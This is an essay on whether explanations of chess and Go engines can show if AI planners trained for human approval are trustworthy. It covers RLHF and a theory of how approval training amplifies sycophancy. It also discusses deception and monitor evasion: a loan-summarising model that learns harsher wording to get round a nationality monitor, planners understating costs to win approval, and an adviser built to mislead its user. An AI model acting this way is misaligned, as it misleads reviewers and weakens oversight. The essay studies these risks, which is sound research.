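# Do Explanations of Chess and Go Engines Tell Us Whether to Trust AI Plans Trained for Human Approval?

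## What game engines and AI planners are trained to do

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that choose moves in those games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and engines' lead over people has grown since. Players use them to prepare for opponents and to find mistakes in their own games. An engine gives moves and numbers but no reasons, so a small field of research has developed to explain engine moves to people.

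AI planners pose a problem that looks similar. A planner here means an AI system that proposes a course of action for people to review before it goes ahead. The reviewer may know less than the system and often has little to go on except the system's own account. Whether the chess problem is useful practice for this one depends a good deal on training, and developers train game engines and planners very differently.

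### What an engine puts out

Stockfish, an open-source program that regularly wins the engine championships, returns an evaluation of the position, a best move (or a ranked list of candidate moves on request) and a principal variation, the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. The evaluation measures how far one side is ahead in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn.

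Centipawns suit the people who build engines better than the people who read them. Lichess, a chess website that runs Stockfish on its users' games, gives the example of a move that loses 300 centipawns. In a level position that is a major blunder, and in a position that is already won it hardly matters. Lichess therefore converts the evaluation into a chance of winning:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

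The formula gives 50% at 0 centipawns, about 59% at +100, about 75% at +300 and about 96% at +900. The 300-centipawn blunder takes a player from 50% to 25% if the game was level, but only from 96% to 90% if the player was nine pawns up. Lichess based these percentages on games between players rated around 2300, who are strong but far weaker than engines. The formula gives 50% for a level position even though many level games end in draws, so the percentage makes most sense as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win.

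Stockfish's developers use another scale. According to the Stockfish FAQ, an evaluation of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning outright against an equally strong engine, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. This scale describes Stockfish playing against itself, so it doesn't contradict the other conversion, which describes people. But unless someone has converted the score, the "+1.00" a club player sees on a screen describes games between engines.

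### How an engine comes to play well

Stockfish works mainly by search. It tries each move and the opponent's replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and keeps the line with the best evaluation after the strongest reply. Then it repeats the search one half-move deeper. There are 20 legal moves at the start of a game and usually more later, so a complete search could reach a depth of perhaps only eight or ten half-moves. Stockfish gets much deeper by discarding most branches early. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, it follows about 1.5 moves per position on average. Because of this, according to its FAQ, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found.

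The evaluation used to be a handwritten formula. In the 2016 version, programmers listed features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, gave each a weight, and added them up. A reader could at least look up which features had moved the total. A neural network now evaluates positions. For the current release, Stockfish 19, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine. They measure proposed changes by playing huge numbers of games between versions and comparing Elo, the standard rating of playing strength.

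AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, dispensed with human chess knowledge altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules and nothing else. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to play out continuations and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays whole games against itself this way, starting from random play. At the end of each game the rules settle the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this quantity small:

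(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's initial estimate of a move towards the search result, and the third only keeps the parameters from growing too large. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 championship version of Stockfish. The fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. The Go version learned in the same way.

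No symbol in that formula stands for a reader. The result comes from the rules and the target probabilities come from the program's own search. If every grandmaster alive found a move ugly or baffling, the training signal would be exactly the same. An engine like this is the standard case of an *indifferent explainer*, one whose reward does not depend on the reader at all. (There are engines of another sort, such as Maia, whose developers trained it to predict the moves that people of a given strength would play. They are useful as sparring partners, but they are not what a player consults to find the best move.)

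### Who supplies the words

Chess engines choose moves without regard to what a reader will think, and they do not explain their choices. Stockfish does not label moves "blunder" or "brilliant"; websites and chess programs add those labels based on its numbers. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls modern engines "silent experts", and the engine it uses, Leela, produces only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

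People therefore have to add any verbal explanation of an engine's move. The oldest method is for a human annotator to play through the principal variation and work out its purpose. Some researchers look inside a neural engine for patterns of activity that match concepts players already have, such as king safety. The newest method gives the engine's output to a language model, which writes the explanation.

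Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) use the last method in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. They take a chess puzzle and use Stockfish to find the player's best move at each turn and up to three of the opponent's strongest replies, which gives a small tree of possible continuations. They then write the tree out as structured text and instruct a language model to describe the strategy in it. The language model selects which branches to mention and supplies a reason for each, though Stockfish has already determined the moves.

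Bhaskar and colleagues integrate the engine and the text generator more closely, connecting Leela's network to a small language model that has direct access to the engine's internal representation of the board. But the language model learned its style of explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The team first trained it on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 15,000 positions, after removing those with illegal moves or mistakes. This kind of filter is much better at catching bad moves than bad reasons for good moves.

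The phrase "the engine's explanation" is imprecise, because the moves and the words have different sources. The moves come from a system trained only to win. The words come from a person or a different model, and that person or model may well have learned partly to suit the reader. Even a number can be adjusted to suit the reader. Lichess grades each game with an accuracy percentage, and its page on the metric explains that the developers tuned the formula to fit players' expectations of "what the accuracy should feel like". This is harmless in a hobby, but the tuning happened outside Stockfish, so studying how Stockfish works would not reveal it.

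### What a planner's training rewards

AI planners that submit their plans for human review are already ordinary products. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's AI programming assistant. The model reads the project's files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. In most sessions it cannot change the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan and let the model proceed, accept it but check each edit, edit the plan directly, or have the model keep planning. In the default mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user, so a user who wants to see a plan first generally has to ask for one.

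The kind of plan such a model tends to write depends on its training. One long-standing method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reference for it is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The OpenAI team first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. The method then has three steps.

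1. People compare outputs. A team of 40 contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. It gives each answer a score, r.
3. The developers train the original model towards answers with high scores. In this step it answered some 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model did the scoring with no person reading along.

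In the standard version of step 2, the scores of two answers A and B fit together like this:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Lichess uses this same curve to convert an advantage on the board into a chance of winning. In RLHF, the curve converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that somebody prefers one to the other. RLHF mainly trains the model to increase a prediction about the reader, while AlphaZero's training objective has no term for the reader.

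Pleasing people and informing them often go together. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often (21% against 41%), so the labelers evidently disliked at least some of the falsehoods they could spot. But Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. If a model trained this way wrote plans instead of answers, a plan would score higher when people like the labelers would approve of it, and it would be scored before anyone had tried it.

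Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs crowd workers do to improve its models, as does its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

They are now used alongside rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on such verifiable outcomes as the dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2, a recent language model, used this approach instead of RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check, which let them avoid a reward model and its errors.

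This complicates the contrast with chess. As far as the code goes, a model that learned to program by passing tests is closer to AlphaZero than to InstructGPT. But the rules of chess define a win, while a test suite is somebody's attempt to define working software and can have gaps. The tests also check only the code, not the paragraph in which the model tells its user what it is about to do and why. If anything in training shaped that paragraph directly, it was probably some judgement of how it reads.

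Many plans have no test at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checkable rewards wherever a developer can get them, but concedes that a program mostly can't check general helpfulness. For open-ended work, developers can fall back on a reward model, or have a language model grade the work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the rubric method depends heavily on how good the grader is.

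Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans without carrying any of them out, because running the experiments would be slow and expensive, and in medicine often infeasible. They used language models to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A frozen copy of the original model graded each new plan, and the reward was mainly the share of requirements it judged satisfied. They also had to cap the length of the plans, which had grown much longer in early runs. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This is decent evidence that the plans improved, since the experts played no part in the reward, but the experts also judged the plans without seeing whether they worked.

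An AI planner trained for human approval learns how its plans look to people, and a chess engine gets no such training. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) considers how to build a chess adviser that steers its user towards defeat. Such an adviser would have to recommend bad moves that look good. Playing against itself could not teach it which moves look good to people, so it would have to learn that from people. RLHF provides this kind of training, although its purpose is to make models more helpful.

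Suppose the work on explaining engines succeeds, and ordinary players can learn from a good explanation to find moves they would never have found alone. They would have understood a system whose training did not depend on whether they understood, agreed or were fooled. Would that show they could rely on a planner's account of its own plan?

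## What counts as an incentive to mislead

Whether people can rely on a planner's account of its plan depends partly on whether the planner gains anything when people misunderstand the plan. We can test this in a particular case by asking whether the explainer's reward would change if the reader's beliefs changed but all the facts stayed the same. The explainer is whatever produces the account a person reads: an engine, a language model describing the engine's output, or a planner describing its own plan. Reward is the number that training pushes up, whether or not the system wants it.

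An explainer has an *incentive to mislead* if, in at least some cases, its reward is higher when the reader believes something false than when the reader believes the truth. For example, a planner might be rewarded according to reviewers' ratings of a plan that will cost £2 million. If reviewers who think it will cost £1 million rate it higher than reviewers who know the true figure, the planner has an incentive to mislead them about cost. AlphaZero has no incentive to mislead because its reward doesn't depend on what the reader believes.

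*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this kind of test. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The system can gain by controlling a variable only if a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. In one example, a system picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. The paper's fix is to reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but the system would gain nothing by it. Replacing the user's opinions with the reader's belief gives the test above, except that the diagram alone doesn't show whether true or false beliefs earn more reward.

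### Intention, error and unfaithfulness

An incentive is a fact about how training assigns reward, so it can exist without any intention to deceive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use the word in much the same way in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training settled on some other behaviour.

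Animals often mislead without intending to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, start with the stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. An image generator trained to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones is like the stick insect. Its training rewards only fooling that network, but it does not decide to fool anything when it draws a picture.

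Some cases are hard to classify. Smith and his co-authors discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get round the monitor or may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and his colleagues think the habit is more likely but don't claim to know. Either way, the incentive is clear from the training set-up.

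*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

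A program may not intend to do what its training gives it an incentive to do. Ward and his co-authors apply their test to a program that other researchers trained to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the right-hand end. Its training rewarded getting the coin, but by this test it never intended to get it. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward and when it favours behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning.

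Inferring intention from behaviour is also unreliable. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Some researchers leave intention out of their definitions of deception, partly because of difficulties like this. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts signals as deceptive if they produce false beliefs and benefit the system that sent them, whatever its mental states. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a similar definition from research on animals. Both definitions describe behaviour, but an incentive to mislead can exist before the system has misled anybody.

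A system can also make false statements by plain error, without any incentive to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the system favours that combination. The paper suggests checking whether falsehoods occur mainly where they benefit the system. A trader who used the tip gains by denying it, while one who didn't use it gains nothing by falsely confessing. For a planner, this means comparing how often it understates costs with how often it overstates them. A lopsided result would suggest an incentive to mislead but not prove one, since a weighted coin could also produce it.

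An explanation is *unfaithful* if it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. In Shkolnikov's example, a user asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. If an experimenter reruns the conversation and allows randomness only after that last question, the model can give different numbers even though its state was identical in every run until then. So the model had not settled on 7 earlier, and if it goes on to say why it chose 7, it is making up a reason afterwards.

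An explanation can be unfaithful without any incentive to mislead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when training checks only the final answer, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score. Such training doesn't push the stated reasoning towards the truth or towards any particular falsehood. Unfaithful explanations can even be useful. A commentator who says that Stockfish's move "takes control of the open file" may well be right about the position, even though the comment doesn't describe the search that chose the move.

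True statements can mislead too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. A planner could do the same by listing only the costs that are low.

### Four kinds of explainer

Explainers fall into four kinds, according to how their reward depends on the reader.

| Kind | What earns reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing about the reader | A chess engine trained to win |
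| Cooperative | The reader's later success | A tutoring program trained to improve pupils' results |
| Approval-seeking | The reader's judgement that the output is good | A language model trained with RLHF |
| Adversarial | The reader's failure | A chess adviser built to make its user lose |

The tutoring example comes from Carroll and colleagues, who observe that a system for ordering maths exercises has, by design, an incentive to change pupils' beliefs and would be useless without one. Like an explainer trained for approval, the system is rewarded according to what people believe, but true beliefs about maths usually earn it more reward. An exception might be a tutor rewarded for exam results, which could gain by exaggerating how hard the exam will be if that makes pupils study more. Even a cooperative explainer can therefore have an incentive to mislead when a false belief would help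 the reader.

An explainer with no reason to mislead may also have no reason to inform. People easily mistake this indifference for cooperation, since neither an indifferent explainer nor a cooperative one is trying to fool them. Suppose a chess position has two winning moves. One wins a rook and is easy to follow, and the other wins forty moves later for reasons no human player can see. A good teacher would show the pupil the first move, but AlphaZero's reward is the same either way, so nothing in its training favours the clearer move or the clearer line of play. If an engine's output suits a learner, that is either by chance or because whoever built the display made it so.

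One benefit of an engine's indifference to approval is that training has not selected its mistakes for being convincing. They come from the limits of its search and evaluation. Training an explainer for approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and dislike, so those that remain are more likely to be convincing.

### When training makes misleading more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly when this kind of training makes a behaviour more common. Its main result holds for any measurable behaviour, including sycophancy, which means endorsing the reader's stated or implied view when it is false.

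They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model. In symbols, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β is the training pressure. The larger it is, the less the penalty for moving matters. The model that does best on this objective is

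π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z_x(β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible response, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives the response, and π_β(y | x) is the probability after training. Z_x(β) is the average of exp(β r) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training makes some of the starting model's responses more likely and others less likely, but adds no new ones.

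Now let g(x, y) measure the behaviour of interest, for example 1 if a response understates a cost and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 of the paper is

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z_x(β)

Cov is the covariance under the starting model. Z_x(β) is always positive, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that responses that show the behaviour tend to have a higher exp(β r) than the rest. To prove the formula, let w = exp(β r). The average of g after training is the starting model's average of g × w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves the covariance of g and w, divided by the average of w.

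Suppose a planner ends each plan with a summary for reviewers. Before training, 70% of its summaries are candid and 30% understate the plan's cost. The reviewers can't check the cost, and they score candid summaries 0 and understated ones 1. In the standard reward model, a gap of 1 means that a reviewer comparing the two would prefer the understated summary about 73% of the time, a clear but not extreme preference.

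At a training pressure of 1, an understated summary has a weight of e, about 2.72, and a candid one has a weight of 1. The share of understated summaries becomes

0.30 × 2.72 / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.54

The theorem gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.30 × 0.70 × 1.72, or 0.36, and dividing it by a Z of 1.52 gives a rise of about 24 percentage points. The table shows results for other pressures and two other rewards.

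| Training pressure β | Understated summaries score 1 higher | Reward does not depend on the summary | Candid summaries score 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 2% |

The middle column shows the indifferent explainer, which has no incentive to mislead but still misleads 30% of the time, however hard the developers train it. The misleading explanations come from something other than this training, perhaps the human writing the model first learned from, which includes plenty of optimistic proposals.

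A low starting rate doesn't give much protection either. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, but this holds only at modest pressure. Each unit of pressure multiplies the odds by 2.72, so a planner that understates 1% of the time would do so only about 3% of the time at a pressure of 1, but 60% of the time at a pressure of 5.

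The effect doesn't require training. Suppose the untrained planner writes four drafts of each summary and passes on the one reviewers score highest. It will pass on an understated summary whenever at least one of the four is understated, which happens 76% of the time. The paper has a matching theorem for this method, known as best-of-N.

Because the theorem involves the exponential of the reward, rare high scores can have a large effect. Suppose one candid summary in twenty is impressive enough to score 5, and the rest still score 0. At a pressure of 0.2 the understated share rises slightly, to 33%, but at a pressure of 1 it falls to 12%. Shapira and his co-authors give a general example of this reversal, so a small trial run may not show whether a longer one will raise or lower the understated share.

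Theorem 1, unlike the test at the start of this section, has no term for what the reader believes. Suppose understated summaries also tend to be shorter, and reviewers like short summaries. Reviewers would give the same scores if they knew the true cost, so by the test there is no incentive to mislead about it, but understatement would still spread. A developer can use the covariance to predict that a misleading behaviour will grow, and the belief test to help explain why. The reason affects the remedy, because telling reviewers the true costs would help if low figures were winning them over, but not if they just liked brevity.

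### How raters' preferences get into the reward

Shapira and colleagues next identify which bias in people's comparisons tilts the reward towards agreement. They consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability p that a rater prefers the agreeing response to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), then average over all the pairs to measure rater bias. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if this measure is positive (Theorem 4). If the fit is imperfect, the result still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the error (Theorem 5).

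Even if agreeing responses win most comparisons, the learned reward may not favour them. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but are so bad in the tenth that they win only 1% of the time. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Raters who like to see users agreed with can push the reward towards opposite answers for users with opposite views, so the bias doesn't favour one side of a debate. The paper offers two possible reasons for this preference. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The paper offers this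 as a conjecture and does not test it. It would be relevant to any planner trained on ratings from the same users who asked for the plans.

They did test how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. For each question, the team generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with publicly available reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and this proportion was similar across three reward models of quite different sizes.

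So on most questions these reward models favoured the correction, which is somewhat reassuring. But the theory also predicts what happens on the rest, and the team tested this with best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses. As N grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

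The paper acknowledges that the two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content. Some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging or confident prose, like the preference for brevity in the planner example. The reward models were also small, at 7 billion parameters or fewer, and companies often use much larger ones. Experiments with human raters, covered later, give more direct evidence about approval.

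### A penalty for agreement

The paper also proposes a correction: subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Theorem 6 gives the right size for it:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its correcting responses. Among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty is meant to remove the sycophancy that RLHF adds while changing as little else as possible.

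For understated costs in the planner example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is exactly 1 at any pressure. This cancels the reviewers' preference, and the share of summaries that understate costs returns to 30%. The penalty was meant only to stop training from raising that share, so it doesn't bring it to zero. A larger penalty would lower the share further, but it would also move the results further from what the reviewers' scores would otherwise produce.

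Shapira et al. did not test this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The practical difficulty is knowing when to apply it. Developers need a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The problem looks even harder for a planner, because detecting understated costs requires a good estimate of the true cost, and a developer who had one could show it to the reviewers.

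### Three harder cases

A weather model trained to match recorded weather has no incentive to mislead, because what people believe doesn't affect whether it rains. It may still be wrong often, and people may plan badly because of it. If a broadcaster retrained the model on viewers' ratings, it would have such an incentive. Viewers probably resent getting soaked unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so the model might get better ratings by overstating the chance of rain. Traffic forecasts are harder to classify, because drivers who expect a jam take another road, and the jam may never form. The reward for an accurate traffic forecast therefore depends on what drivers believe, even though nobody rates the forecast.

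A salesman who sincerely believes his pitch has an incentive to mislead if he earns commission and the product is worse than he thinks. He isn't lying, and under the usual definition, summarised by Carroll and colleagues, he isn't deceiving anyone either, because deception involves a speaker who thinks the claim is false. But a firm that keeps only its most successful salesmen may end up with people who sincerely overrate its products. Training on approval could have the same effect on a planner. If low estimates of cost win approval, the planner might learn to make low estimates as well as report them, and a test of whether it believed its own summary would find nothing wrong.

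An engine that plays poker has an incentive to mislead its opponent, since it wins more when a weak hand passes for a strong one. Shkolnikov notes that programs were optimising this kind of bluff long before modern language models. If a student later studies the engine's calculations for the same hand, the student's beliefs don't affect how many chips the engine wins, so the engine, like Stockfish, has no incentive to mislead the student. An incentive to mislead always has a particular target, and a poker engine's opponent and its student are normally different people. When a planner is trained on its reviewers' approval, the people who study its explanation are also the people whose beliefs determine its reward.

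## What studies of explaining engine moves have found

Chess and Go engines have no incentive to mislead people, so studies of their moves show how well explanation works without that problem. Some researchers have tested what people learn from the moves alone. Others have asked language models to explain the moves and then checked the explanations. Training may have given the language models incentives of this kind, but most of their mistakes in these studies seem to come from not understanding the position.

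### Teaching grandmasters without words

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's neural network. For each position the network produces a long list of internal values, z. A concept is a matching list of weights, v, and multiplying the two gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find one, the team took the line of play AlphaZero preferred in some position and a worse line that its search had also considered. They then looked for the simplest v, meaning the one with the smallest total weight, that satisfied

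v · z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v · z(worse line, move t), for every move t

The result is something the preferred line has more of than the alternative. (For things AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality runs the other way.)

Most of the concepts found this way were no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the team took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

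Each grandmaster then worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved a new set. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers deliberately didn't name the concepts or explain the moves, because generated descriptions can fail.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
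|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results got better on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and stand better, while the same sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't on h6.

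The study had no control group. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, or after seeing lines unrelated to the concepts. The team did run the second check on the AI student, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from the concept positions. Schut and colleagues concede that part of the grandmasters' gain could be priming, since a player who has seen a few strange solutions starts looking for strange moves. They argue that players this good already look for them.

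The study also had very little data, with four people and about fifty puzzles at each stage. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If the 13 concepts are treated as independent, eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

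AlphaZero did none of the teaching here. The researchers chose which of its ideas to teach and which examples to show.

### What Go players picked up

Go offers far more data, but from less controlled conditions. Strong engines became available to the public in 2017, a year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual decisions in Go games had been fairly stable until then. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two percentage points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

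The same review reports the closest thing to a control group in this literature. Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Players were not randomly assigned to the army, and military service may have limited their Go study in other ways, but the comparison makes it much harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend.

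Players can improve without understanding more. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched engine choices far more often since 2017, which suggests that players copy the engine's solutions and pass them on. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that Shin and colleagues also found more innovation in openings between 2018 and 2021. This doesn't settle whether players understand more, because a move that is new to human play can still be copied from an engine.

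Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the outcome in one part of the board depends on the others, which they call tension. They were looking for something harder to copy than a single move. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, predicts who will end up controlling each point. The team adds a stone at random and has KataGo predict again. If the prediction changes for two groups of stones at once, the team links them, more strongly if they are close together. They repeat this many times, and also link groups to contested empty areas. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links. It is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

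In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was roughly flat until about 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and settled above its old level. Recent professionals also resemble engines more closely on a plot of the distance between successive moves against the number of stones captured. General improvement can't easily explain the rise in tension, because among ordinary players tension falls with skill and is highest in beginners' games, mainly because of messy local fights.

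Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned a more interconnected style from AI, but the dates only partly support this. The rise in interconnected play began eight years before any program beat a top professional. They link its start to the first reasonably good Go programs, but they have no comparison group. People also still handle interconnected positions worse than engines do. In balanced games, professionals' error rates climb through the late middlegame, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

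None of these studies tested explanations in words. Players had the engines' moves and evaluations, along with their own and their teachers' interpretations. The army comparison and the grandmaster experiment have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that people can learn from an expert engine that was not designed to teach them.

### Putting the moves into words

Cui and colleagues tested their method of turning a tree of Stockfish's moves into text, described earlier, by giving the text to a reader and seeing how well the reader then played. For most of the work, the reader was a language model. They used two OpenAI models from 2025: o3, which is fairly good at chess for a language model, and gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker. Both models also took turns writing the text.

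The test covered 100 Lichess puzzles. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers took Stockfish's three best replies, had the reader answer each one, and continued from the reply that the reader had handled worst. This matters because a description can look perfect as long as the opponent plays the predicted moves. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and Lichess's formula converted the evaluation into a chance of winning.

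| What the reader received | o3 reading | gpt-oss-120b reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% | 19.5% |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 61.1% | 32.0% |
| o3's description of the move tree | 81.3% | 58.0% |
| o3's description, revised | 85.1% | 65.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b's description of the move tree | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b's description, revised | 67.8% | 52.5% |
| The raw move tree | 85.1% | 60.2% |
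| (Stockfish's own best play) | 87.7% | 87.7% |

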